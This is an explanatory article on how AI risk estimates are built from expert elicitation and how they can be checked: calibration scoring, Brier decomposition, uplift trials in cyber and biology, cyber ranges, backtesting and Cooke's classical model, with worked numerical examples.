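# Expert miscalibration and the validation of AI risk estimates

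## How AI risk estimates are made and what calibration means

An AI risk estimate gives the probability of a harm that AI systems might cause or help people cause, or a quantity such as the yearly damage in dollars. Most of these harms have no long record of past cases, so many estimates start from expert judgement, and their quality depends on how well the experts turn what they know into numbers. Calibration is one part of that skill. When a calibrated person gives events a 70% probability, about 70% of them happen.

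In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked a workshop of cybersecurity specialists to estimate the chance that a criminal group succeeds in developing malware with the help of a language model of a stated ability. In their scenario, the group breaks into a large American company by targeted phishing, installs malware, spreads through the network and then steals data or money or collects a ransom. The workshop covered only the malware step, and participants had to assume that the phishing had worked and that the group had full access to the model's abilities.

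To specify those abilities, the organisers used Cybench, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) of 40 hacking exercises that lists the fastest human team's time for each. They chose five exercises, with times from 7 minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked participants how likely the group was to succeed if that was the hardest exercise the model could solve. They told participants that the chance without any model was 25%. The answers were 30–35% for the models of early 2025 and 40–65% for a hypothetical model that had mastered the benchmark.

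Researchers ask people to estimate an attack's chance of success because it is a latent quantity, a value that matters to a risk estimate but that nobody can observe directly. As Lorenz and Fritz (2026) point out in *Scalable Delphi*, nobody can run controlled experiments on real adversaries. Benchmark scores measure what a model can do on exercises, not how often a gang using that model gets its malware to work inside a defended company. Older crime statistics describe attackers who had no such help, and part of the question concerned models that did not yet exist.

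### Asking experts in rounds

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting estimates of probabilities or quantities, with their uncertainty, from people who know a field. When questioned casually, people often stay close to the first number they see, give ranges that are too narrow, go along with the group, or interpret an ambiguous question in different ways. *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, by Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, lists these problems among the reasons for using a protocol.

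The established procedure is the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, developed in the 1950s. Experts receive the same briefing, and each privately writes down an estimate with reasons. A facilitator removes the names, circulates a summary of where the answers agree and differ, and asks everyone to estimate again, repeating this until the answers settle. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. The study covered 24 kinds of AI risk. For each kind they knew about, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was over the next five years. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. For 18 of the 24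 risks, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm was at least 10%, assuming nobody took new measures against them.

The malware workshop used a modified Delphi called the IDEA protocol, short for Investigate, Discuss, Estimate and Aggregate:

1. Each expert studies the question, looks for evidence and makes a private first estimate.
2. The experts see one another's estimates and discuss them with a facilitator, who asks what could make the true value higher or lower.
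3. Each expert makes a second private estimate.
4. An analyst combines the second estimates mathematically, most often with a plain average.

The discussion is meant to clarify the wording, share evidence and test the reasoning, not to reach consensus. The workshop allowed 15 minutes per exercise: seven and a half for the first estimate, five for discussion and two and a half for the revision. In that time, one participant moved from 75% to 30% on the easiest exercise.

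To estimate a quantity under the protocol, an expert gives the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two bounds. The bounds come first so that experts consider the extremes before settling on a best guess. Since experts choose their own level of confidence, the analyst then rescales every range to a common level, often 80%. Suppose an expert gives a best guess of 40 and a range of 30 to 60, with 50% confidence. The analyst multiplies the distance from the best guess to each bound by 80/50, which gives a range of 24 to 72. Experts are less overconfident when they have to name their own confidence level.

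Hemming and colleagues illustrate the process with a question about the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on one part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, every expert but one gave 0.50 or less, and the outlier pulled the group average up to 10.16. After the discussion, three people changed their answers and the average fell to 0.32. The true figure was 0.14. A single outlier can distort a small group's average, and we can tell that the discussion made this average more accurate because the true density is known.

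### What a risk model does with the answers

A risk model breaks a harmful scenario into steps and quantities that people can estimate separately and then combine. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, build theirs from three terms: how often someone sets the chain of events going, how likely the chain is to run to its end, and how much harm follows. For deliberate attacks they split the first term into the number of attackers and the attempts each makes in a year. The malware scenario then becomes a product:

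expected yearly damage = groups × attempts per group × P(phishing works) × P(malware works, once phishing has) × P(group reaches its goal, once the malware works) × damage per successful attack

If a language model raises the probability of the malware step from 25% to 50% and nothing else changes, expected damage doubles. Errors in the probabilities multiply in the same way. If each of three estimated probabilities is two thirds of its true value, their product is 8/27 of the true product, or about 30%.

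The modellers use Monte Carlo simulation to carry the experts' uncertainty into the final estimate. They fit a probability curve to each best guess and its range, draw a random value from every curve, compute the total damage, and repeat this many times. The spread of the results gives the range around the final figure, so if the experts' ranges are too narrow, the final range will tend to be too narrow as well. Murray and colleagues expect the method to understate the total when rare, enormous losses make up much of the risk, even if the experts' ranges are good, because those ranges cover uncertainty about the average but not the variation around it.

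### Calibration, accuracy, resolution and coverage

Estimates can be judged on their accuracy, calibration and resolution. Accuracy is how close the estimates are to the true values or outcomes. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies over a set of judgements, and miscalibration is a systematic mismatch between the two. Resolution is how well a forecaster's numbers separate events that happen often from events that happen rarely.

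For events that either happen or do not, the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. Count an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, subtract the outcome from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the events. Zero is perfect, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. When a forecaster uses a limited set of probabilities, the score splits exactly into three parts:

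Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

The first two parts, reliability and resolution, are calculated from groups of events that received the same stated probability, with each group weighted by its size. Reliability is the average squared gap between a group's stated probability and the share of its events that happened. It measures miscalibration, so despite the name, lower is better. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's share and the base rate, which is the share of all events that happened. Higher resolution is better. Uncertainty is the base rate times one minus the base rate. It depends only on the events, so forecasters cannot change it.

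If six of ten events happen, a forecaster who gave each one a 90% probability has a reliability term of (0.9 − 0.6)², or 0.09, a resolution term of zero, and a Brier score of 0.33. The table compares this forecaster with three others who forecast the same ten events.

| Stated probabilities | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 0.09 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
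| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 80% for five (four happen), 40% for five (two happen) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| 80% for the six that happen, 20% for the four that do not | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.04 |

Calibration is useful, but on its own it is a poor measure of accuracy. The forecaster in the second row is perfectly calibrated because they always state the base rate, but their forecasts don't help distinguish one event from another. In the malware workshop, such a person would give the same answer for a weak model and a strong one, although the question was meant to show how the answer changes with the model. The forecaster in the last row is miscalibrated, since everything they gave 80% happened and nothing they gave 20% did, yet they have by far the best score.

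For ranges, the corresponding check is coverage, the share of true values that fall inside them. If an expert gives 70% confidence ranges for ten similar questions, about seven should contain the true value. If only four do, the ranges were probably too narrow. The width of the ranges also matters, because an expert can get high coverage by making every range too wide to be informative.

Calibration describes a set of judgements, so a single surprise doesn't show that someone is miscalibrated. A calibrated person who says 90% will be wrong one time in ten. If ten independent events each have a 90% chance, eight or fewer of them will happen about 26% of the time, so a count of eight is only weak evidence of miscalibration. Six or fewer will happen only about 1.3% of the time, so the record of the forecaster in the first row does suggest miscalibration. These figures assume that the events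 are independent. Ten forecasts that all depend on one technical breakthrough may provide little more evidence than a single forecast.

The shortage of evidence is worse for latent quantities, which can't be observed directly. If one criminal group gets its malware to work, the true chance of success could have been 25% or 65%. To tell which, researchers would need to observe many attempts by similar groups, using similar AI models against similar defences.

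### Knowing a field and stating probabilities about it

A specialist may know exactly how malware evades detection but have no practice in judging whether that makes an attack 30% or 60% likely to succeed. Saeri and colleagues note that their own panel consisted of specialists in AI risk without a track record as forecasters, and that the percentages "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Hemming and colleagues report that age, experience, publications and peer recommendations are useful for finding candidates but are very poor guides to who will give good judgements. The best guide is past performance on closely related questions, but organisers rarely have that information. Some therefore create a record by testing experts on questions with known answers, an approach that Roger Cooke turned into a formal scoring method.

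Specialists sometimes make numerical mistakes. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the risk-modelling method to nine kinds of cyberattack and convened a panel of nine experts for one of them, ransomware against a small company. For one factor, an expert gave attackers with AI help a value three times lower than the baseline for attackers without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline. Another expert gave the same value at every level of AI ability. Organisers of such panels know about the problem, so they give advice on forecasting, run short calibration exercises, and have superforecasters (people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) question the experts' reasons.

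Their methodology paper also describes a test in which the team altered three of twelve probabilities, along with the written reasons for them, before sending the list to a cybersecurity expert. The expert objected to all three. This is good evidence, though from only one person, that a specialist can spot a number that is badly out of line. The test did not measure whether events this expert calls 25% likely happen a quarter of the time.

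### Ground truth and reference standards

Ground truth is the actual value or outcome against which someone could score an estimate. An insurer, for example, can check a model of flood risk against flood records. No such record exists for catastrophic AI risks, and *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) observes that waiting for one would defeat the purpose of the models. People who want to judge an estimate therefore need a reference standard, which is whatever they use in place of ground truth and may itself contain error. In work on AI risk, the reference standard is very often the answers of a human panel.

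The need for such a standard has grown because language models now make some of the estimates. Human panels are slow and expensive. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a three-round Delphi study takes three to four months, with experts who may charge several hundred dollars an hour. The ransomware model alone required 50 estimates from each panellist, each with a range and reasons, and the nine models together need thousands. Suitable experts are also scarce. Jackson and colleagues consider both deep knowledge of the risk domain and a good grasp of AI development necessary for meaningful answers, and nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts whom Murray and colleagues approached for the ransomware panel took part. A language model playing a set of expert roles can produce the same number of estimates quickly and cheaply, and on many quantities its estimates are close to the human ones.

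Agreement with human answers measures accuracy only if the human answers are accurate. Suppose the true chance in the malware question is 50% and the experts say 30%. One language model says 32% and another says 48%. The first is 2 points from the experts' answer but 18 from the true chance, while the second is 18 points from the experts' answer but only 2 from the true chance. A team that picks its estimator by agreement with the panel would pick the worse one, and could not discover the mistake from the comparison. The researchers who make these comparisons acknowledge this problem. Murray and colleagues write that all their experts might be far from the true value, and Lorenz and Fritz treat agreement with experts only as corroboration, because experts are fallible.

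An error in one estimate can carry over into several studies. The 25% baseline in the malware workshop was an estimate that professional forecasters had made for another study. The organisers showed it to the participants with the question, and on the easiest exercise all seven final answers fell between 25.5% and 30%. Hemming and colleagues would withhold background figures until after the first round because experts tend to stay close to them, although a question about the difference AI makes does need some baseline. Lorenz and Fritz put the same question and baseline to panels of language models and compared the results with the workshop's. If the right baseline was 10% or 50%, the forecasters' error affects both the human and the model answers, and comparing the two would not reveal it.

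## Finding outcomes to score an estimate against

When an estimate and its reference standard share an error, only a real-world outcome can expose it. What the estimate is about determines how soon an outcome arrives and how much it reveals.

Some estimates can be checked within a year or two. In the summer of 2025, a nonprofit called Active Site ran a trial in which novices attempted biology lab work, about half of them with access to language models. Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters what share of each group would succeed, and could score the answers within months (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

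Estimates about distant events take much longer to score. If someone gives a probability that AI will cause a global catastrophe by 2100 and none happens, nobody can score the estimate until 2100, long after governments and companies have acted on it. A partial remedy is to ask the same people about nearer milestones. Parry and colleagues asked what share of novices with AI help would succeed if someone repeated the trial in 2026 or in 2030, and the median answers were 7% and 11%. A good record on such questions would support a forecast for 2100 only if the skill carries over to much longer periods.

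Forecasts of rare catastrophes may be hard to score even when their deadlines are near. The same forecasters' median estimate was a 0.3% chance that humans would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. By 2029 we should know whether such an outbreak happened, but we will still know very little about whether 0.3% was a good estimate.

Many AI risk estimates are conditional and can't be scored if the condition isn't met. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* includes a survey about worms, which are malicious programs that spread between computers by themselves. Respondents estimated the probability that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026, assuming AI had made the ability to build the most dangerous worms widely available. If that ability stays scarce, their answers can't be scored against what happens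 in 2026. The malware question has a similar condition. Murray and colleagues tell experts to imagine a model that solves the named exercise, and all easier ones, more than 90% of the time but mostly fails at anything harder. There may never be a real model that fits that description exactly.

Counterfactual quantities, such as how much of this year's ransomware damage would have happened without AI, can't be observed because only one version of the year takes place. A randomised trial can estimate the average effect of AI by giving it to some participants and not others, then comparing the two groups' results. It can't show how any one participant would have done in the other group.

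### What a single outcome can show

A quarter of the forecasters put the risk of the 2028 outbreak at 0.005% or less, and a quarter put it at 1% or more. Those figures differ by a factor of 200, but a year without an outbreak would barely help us choose between them. Such a year has a probability of 99.995% on the lower estimate and 99% on the higher one, so it would favour the lower estimate by a factor of only 1.01. An outbreak would favour the higher estimate by a factor of 200, but even the forecasters who said 1% thought one was very unlikely.

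A forecast can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose analysts warn of a 40% chance that a worm will exploit a certain software flaw, companies rush to repair the flaw, and no worm appears. The analysts get a Brier score of 0.16, while someone who said 5% gets a better score of 0.0025. But 40% may have been a good estimate of what would have happened without the repairs. The same problem affects the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, whose participants assumed that nobody would take new measures. Once somebody does, their estimates no longer apply to actual conditions.

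This is already a practical problem in cybersecurity. According to the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), two models showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had measured in April 2026, and international warnings followed. If attacks stay rare, the reason may be that the danger was small or that defenders acted on the warnings. Forecasters can make their estimates easier to judge by stating which precautions they assume and giving a separate probability for the case in which people act on the warning.

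### How many trials a rare event needs

Suppose that a catastrophe has probability p in each of n independent trials. The chance of seeing none at all is (1 − p)ⁿ. To reject a proposed rate at the 5% level, an analyst needs a run of quiet trials so long that it would happen at most 5% of the time if the rate were correct:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

| Proposed rate per trial | Quiet trials needed to reject it |
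|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.3% | 998 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

The number of trials needed is roughly 3 divided by the proposed rate. These figures are minimums because they assume that no event occurs. If the proposed rate is 1% and the true rate is 0.1%, the estimate is ten times too high, but 299 trials will still include at least one event about 26% of the time.

Each year is one trial of an annual estimate, so rejecting a 1% annual risk of catastrophe would take 299 years without one, and rejecting a 0.1% risk would take almost three thousand. The technology, the attackers and the defences would also have to stay the same throughout for the years to count as repeated trials. Ten years without a catastrophe give almost no reason to doubt a 1% annual risk, because they would happen 90% of the time if the estimate were correct. Rejecting even the 10% five-year estimates in the study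 by Saeri and colleagues would take 29 periods without the event, or 145 years.

Years without an event can still rule out high rates. Twenty such years, for example, rule out annual rates above about 14%. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological weapons attacks puts an upper bound on the risk. But that bound comes mostly from years when attackers had little or no help from AI, so it may not hold for the years a new estimate covers.

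Events with many opportunities to happen are much easier to study. If each of 299 companies has a 1% chance per year of a certain kind of break-in, one year could provide all 299 trials. The trials would have to be independent, and a flaw in software that all the companies use would make them much less so. Nobody can test an annual catastrophe estimate directly in any useful time, but people can test some of the more frequent steps that go into it.

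### Testing parts of a risk model

Jackson and colleagues use the term "partial validation" for reviewing particular components of a risk model when nobody can validate the whole. They suggest using randomised trials of specific scenarios, such as studies of how much better novice hackers do with unrestricted access to an AI model. They also advise comparing the trial data with the risk model's estimates before adding the data to it. A risk model already adjusted to fit a trial will agree with that trial even if its other estimates are poor.

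Their workshop also covered checks that need no outcomes. An analyst can vary one input at a time to see how far the final figure moves, or test whether the ranking of the most important inputs stays the same when different people supply the numbers. These checks help find where an error would most distort the estimate, but a risk model can pass them and still give a wrong estimate.

Murray and colleagues make a similar distinction about their own work under the heading "Ground Truth Validation". They had compared the results of independent methods to build trust in them, but they acknowledge that both methods could agree and still be wrong. They therefore want to pre-register predictions for cybersecurity uplift studies, which measure how much AI help changes people's success at a task. Pre-registering means depositing a dated copy of the predictions before the study, so nobody can change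 them later. They expect the results of these studies to be the least noisy ground truth they can predict in advance.

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published such a test of a risk model. The nearest case is the Active Site trial, described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) and pre-registered before participants began. Parry and colleagues collected forecasts for the trial after it had started but before the results were in, and these came from people, not a risk model.

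The trial put 153 novices in a laboratory for eight weeks. The main measure was whether they completed three tasks: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that researchers use as a tool. The median forecast was that 12% would succeed with the internet alone and 27% with language models as well. The actual rates were 6.6% (5 of 76) and 5.2% (4 of 77).

The forecast of a 27% success rate with AI was almost certainly too high, because at that rate the probability of four or fewer successes would have been less than one in a million. The evidence against the forecast of 12% without AI is weak, because at that rate five or fewer successes would have happened about 9% of the time. Together, the forecasts imply that AI multiplies the success rate by 2.25. The trial's estimate of this ratio was 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62, so the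 trial did not rule out the predicted ratio.

The interval is so wide because few people succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4%, for which about 75 people per group would give a 90% chance of detecting the difference. At the low success rate they saw without AI, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. The lack of a significant difference therefore doesn't show that there was no uplift. Participants with language models were ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked, and an analysis that pooled the tasks estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. The researchers chose the pooled analysis after the fact, so it is weaker evidence than if they had predicted an effect of that size.

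A trial like this also checks only one step on the way to a catastrophe. Before the results, the forecasters said how a future trial would change their estimates of outbreak risk. If 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. Repeating the trial could test those success rates, but the step from them to a 0.7% risk would remain a judgement.

### How uplift studies can mislead

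Whether an estimate looks accurate can depend on the task used to check it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy on computer-based biology problems from about 5% to over 17%. The laboratory trial found no such improvement in completing the core tasks. Both results may be correct, but a modeller who checked an estimate about laboratory work against the computer tasks could easily confirm a number that is much too high.

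Results also go out of date quickly. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, gave 157 participants a set of hacking challenges, half of them with AI help. The trial ran from September 2025 to January 2026. Its estimates of uplift on complete attacks were mostly not statistically significant, and almost nobody finished the harder ones. The same team later gave the challenges to AI agents available in April 2026 (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*). The agents solved every one in under an hour, with little guidance and for less than $20 in total. We could still use the trial to score a prediction about people using chatbots in late 2025, but it would be a poor check on a prediction about attackers in the second half of 2026.

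It is also hard to keep the two groups different in the right way. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people experienced in running uplift studies. The interviewees' concerns included AI tools leaking into the control group, models changing during a study, and shifting ideas of what "without AI" should mean. The organisers of the Active Site trial blocked AI tools on the network, but four of the 76 people in the internet group still reported using AI occasionally. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, according to an essay by one of its co-authors (METR, 2026). Participants may also be worse at using AI than a determined criminal would be. For instance, 40% of those with language models never uploaded a picture for help with a problem.

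Publication is also selective. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were not expected to be published because of commercial or security concerns. If alarming results are more likely to stay secret, comparing estimates with published trials will make high estimates look less accurate than they are. The bias could also go the other way, so it helps to know in advance that a trial exists and who will publish it.

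### Cyber ranges

A cyber range is an artificial computer network on which people or AI systems can practise attacks. Researchers can use one to test whether an attacker with known abilities can get through a chain of steps, and with AI systems they can run hundreds of attempts at a reasonable cost. Repeating attempts on one network doesn't solve the sample-size problem, because even 299 attempts mainly provide evidence about that network. An estimate about companies in general needs many networks that differ in the ways real companies do.

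Testing an AI system by itself can give a wrong estimate of what people can do with it. In *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave 40 people with varying experience eight hours to find weaknesses in a test network. They matched the participants in 20 pairs and gave one member of each pair a language model. The people with the model found more genuine weaknesses and reached more machines. The same model running by itself for the same time did not get into any internal machine. A team that used only the automated run to check an estimated probability of success would have concluded that the internal network could not be breached.

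Most ranges also lack defenders who notice and respond to attacks, so a model's success rate on them is probably higher than it would be against a well-defended company. Sperisen and colleagues argue for adding active defenders, partly because AI may help defenders too, and warn that passive networks may soon become too easy to be useful. If every new model succeeds every time, the results can't help distinguish a 70% chance of real-world success from a 95% chance.

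### Trends in real attacks

Security companies collect threat intelligence, which includes data on how often real attackers try certain methods and how often they succeed. These data are much closer to what a risk model estimates than the results of any trial. For example, one model by Murray and colleagues predicts a large rise in "double extortion" attacks per criminal group once AI systems master BountyBench, a benchmark based on real software flaws. In these attacks, criminals lock a victim's data and also threaten to publish it. Murray and colleagues think the rise would be large enough for threat-intelligence teams to see, so the prediction could be checked.

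If a risk model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and consistent yearly records show no change, that would be significant evidence against the model. A rise that matches the prediction is weaker evidence for the model, because attacks might increase for other reasons, such as higher ransom payments, the end of a police operation, or a new flaw in popular software. AI ability is also growing, so almost any steady rise in attacks will correlate with it.

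The pace of change makes this worse. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Lyptus Research estimates that AI hacking ability has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, it more than quadruples in a year, while reports about attacks may arrive months late. Murray and colleagues recommend recording the ability of both the best closed models and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. AISI found that the strongest open-weight model it had tested, from June 2026, did about as well on narrow hacking tasks as a closed model from February. If attackers mainly use open-weight models, an analyst who tracks only closed ones will expect the effects several months too early and may wrongly reject a good estimate.

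### Incident records and backtesting

Backtesting means applying a risk model to a past period and comparing its output with what happened. In principle, an analyst could use records of past attacks to check the model's estimates of the number of attempts, the success rate and the damage, but Jackson and colleagues describe several obstacles. Organisations choose what to report, sources differ widely on how much damage an attack caused, and many records list an incident without describing the tools behind it. Public lists of software flaws usually don't record whether AI helped to find or exploit them, even when other sources confirm that it did.

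Changes in reporting can look like changes in risk. Suppose there are 200 AI-assisted attacks every year, and investigators recognise 10% of them in one year and 30% in the next. Recorded attacks will rise from 20 to 60 even though the actual number hasn't changed. A prediction that attacks would triple would then look correct when checked against the records.

A match on total damage can also hide errors in individual parameters. If a model has twice the true number of attempts and half the true chance of success, the errors cancel in the total. The model will still be a poor guide to which step to defend, and its total will be wrong as soon as one of the numbers changes. It is better to backtest each parameter separately where the records allow it. The analyst also has to set aside some incidents that nobody used to build the model. Murray and colleagues rely heavily on historical rates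 and case studies to estimate risk without AI, and testing those estimates on the same cases would show very little.

Past data can also lose its value as a baseline. Jackson and colleagues expect it to become increasingly hard to find attacks that definitely involved no frontier AI, because attackers will use it in ways that leave no obvious sign. They write that researchers may then be able to estimate uplift only through studies with recruited participants.

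### A plan for one parameter

The malware step shows how such a study could test an estimate. Researchers can't pay criminal groups to attack real companies, so the experts would have to predict the result of the trial. They would use the same method and reasoning as for the real parameter, but with a full description of the participants, the AI model, the test networks and the time limit. Suppose they predict that 25% of participants will succeed without AI and 50% with it, which is an uplift of 25 percentage points, and they give the uplift an 80% range of 15 to 35 points. A panel of language models could register its own prediction from the same description, so that both panels can be scored against the same outcome.

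For the trial, the organisers recruit 400 people with some technical training and assign 200 at random to each group. The study is large but realistic. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a trial of help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that had 527 usable teams. Each participant gets eight hours to make a harmless test program run on a protected computer and stay undetected for a set time. The organisers use several isolated networks with active defenders. They keep the same version of the AI model throughout and decide beforehand whether its safeguards stay on. This choice could change the result considerably, because half of the participants with AI help in the trial by Aguirre and colleagues had requests refused. Judges who don't know which group a participant belongs to decide whether the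 attempt succeeded. They also record partial progress on a preregistered scale, in case few people finish.

The organisers should run a small pilot first. If only 3% of participants succeed without AI, the organisers need to make the task easier, allow more time or recruit more people, and the experts then need to make a new prediction before the main trial.

The measured uplift can differ from the predicted 25 points because the experts were unsure and because 400 people are only a sample. If the experts' uncertainty roughly follows a bell curve, their 80% range corresponds to a standard deviation of 7.8 points. Chance variation in the trial has a standard deviation of about 4.7 points, so the combined standard deviation is √(7.8² + 4.7²), or about 9.1 points. If the prediction is sound, the measured uplift should therefore fall between 7 and 43 points about 95% of the time, and a result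 outside that range would count against it. The predicted success rate of 25% without AI can be tested separately. If it is right, the control group's success rate should fall between 19% and 31% about 95% of the time.

| Result | What it would mean for the prediction |
|---|---|
| Control group 19–31%, uplift 7–43 points | The trial gives no strong reason to reject it |
| Control group 19–31%, uplift below 7 points | The predicted uplift was too high |
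| Control group 19–31%, uplift above 43 points | The predicted uplift was too low |
| Control group below 19% or above 31% | The baseline was wrong, and the uplift needs a separate analysis |

If AI made no difference, this trial would have about a 95% chance of producing an uplift below 7 points. With 100 people per group, chance variation would be larger and the acceptable results would widen to between 5 and 45 points. That smaller trial would have only about a 79% chance of producing an uplift below the lower limit if AI made no difference, so a mistaken prediction would pass about one time in five. If the experts had given a range of 20 to 30 points instead of 15 to 35, the acceptable results in the trial of 400 people would narrow to between 13 and 37 points. Experts who give very wide ranges are harder to prove wrong, so the organisers should report the width of each range next to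 the result.

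## Testing experts on questions with known answers

A trial of 400 people takes months and checks a single estimate. Organisers can test the experts themselves much sooner by asking seed questions, whose answers the organisers already know or will soon learn. If an expert's ranges miss the true answer half the time on questions from their own field, there is little reason to trust the ranges they give for a quantity that nobody can check.

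The best-developed procedure of this kind is the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Nuclear safety engineers were early users, and scientists used it to advise the authorities during the long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

### How the classical model works

1. The organisers write the target questions, which nobody can answer from data, and a set of seed questions from the same field, usually about ten.
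2. Each expert answers both sets with three numbers per question: a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. The expert thinks the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the first number, a 50% chance of lying below the second and a 95% chance of lying below the third. The outer two numbers therefore form a 90% range.
3. The analyst counts where the true answers to the seed questions fall.
4. From those counts and the width of the ranges, the analyst computes a calibration score and an information score for each expert.
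5. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and uses the weights to combine the answers to the target questions.

In a study of food poisoning, one seed question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested in the United States in 2016 contained salmonella. The answer was 200. Specialists are not expected to know the exact figure, but they should be able to give a sensible range.

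An expert's three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals. If the expert is calibrated, the true values should fall in them with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05). Write s₁ to s₄ for the shares that actually fall in each interval and N for the number of seed questions. The formulas, which Cooke (2016) sets out in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, are:

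relative information: I(s|p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

test statistic: 2N × I(s|p)

calibration score: the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom is at least as large as the test statistic

Relative information, which is summed over the intervals, measures how far the observed shares are from the expected ones, and it is zero when they match. An interval that contains none of the true answers adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's percentiles were right, the test statistic would vary by chance, roughly following a chi-square distribution.

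Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. Two true values fall below the 5th percentile, three between the 5th and the 50th, two between the 50th and the 95th, and three above the 95th. The shares are 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, so

I = 0.2 ln(0.2/0.05) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.45) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.45) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05)

I = 0.277 − 0.122 − 0.162 + 0.538 = 0.531

The test statistic is 2 × 10 × 0.531, or about 10.6, and the calibration score is about 0.014.

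Half of the true values fell outside this expert's 90% ranges, when about one in ten would be expected to. The score means that a calibrated expert would get results at least this far off only about 1.4% of the time, not that this expert has a 1.4% chance of being calibrated. The chi-square distribution is only approximate for so few questions, and adding up the exact probabilities of all results at least this bad gives about 1%. Either way, the ranges were very probably too narrow.

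The table compares this expert with three others who answered ten questions.

| True values in the four intervals | Outside the 90% range | Test statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 5, 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.68 |
| 1, 4, 3, 2 | 3 | 3.6 | 0.31 |
| 2, 3, 2, 3 | 5 | 10.6 | 0.014 |
| 0, 10, 0, 0 | 0 | 16.0 | 0.001 |

The expert in the last row has the worst score despite perfect coverage, because all ten true values were below the expert's median. This person consistently guesses too high. The second row shows that a ten-question test is lenient, since an expert whose 90% ranges miss 30% of the time still gets a respectable 0.31. With the same proportion of true values in each part of the expert's ranges, the score would be 0.07 on twenty questions and 0.014 on thirty.

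The classical model also rewards narrow ranges, to discourage experts from giving ranges too wide to be useful. For each question, the analyst takes the smallest interval that holds every expert's percentiles and the true value, and extends it by 10% at each end. The information score measures how concentrated the expert's probability is compared with an even spread over that interval. If rⱼ is the share of the interval's length that lies between two neighbouring percentiles, and pⱼ is the probability the expert places there, the score for one question is Σ pⱼ ln(pⱼ / rⱼ). The analyst averages this over the questions. On a scale from 0 to 100, percentiles of 20, 40 and 60 score 0.56, while 30, 40 and 50, a range half as wide, score 1.15.

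An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off. The next table uses a cut-off of 0.05.

| Expert | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.38 | 52% |
| B | 0.31 | 1.15 | 0.36 | 48% |
| C | 0.014 | 1.60 | 0.02 | 0% |

Expert C sounds the most certain but gets no weight because of the cut-off, and would get only 3% without it. Information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by factors of thousands, so experts can't make up for bad calibration by giving narrow ranges. The cut-off also has a theoretical purpose, which is to ensure that experts get the best long-run score by stating what they really believe. In practice, the analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined panel the best score on the seed questions.

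### What the studies found

Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, reviewed 33 professional studies that used the method between 2006 and March 2015. Only 87 of 320 experts had a calibration score above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. Most of the studies had ten seed questions. An expert whose 90% ranges miss the true value on five of ten questions can score at most 0.014, so scores below 0.005 suggest that many experts missed at least half the time or that their errors leaned heavily in one direction.

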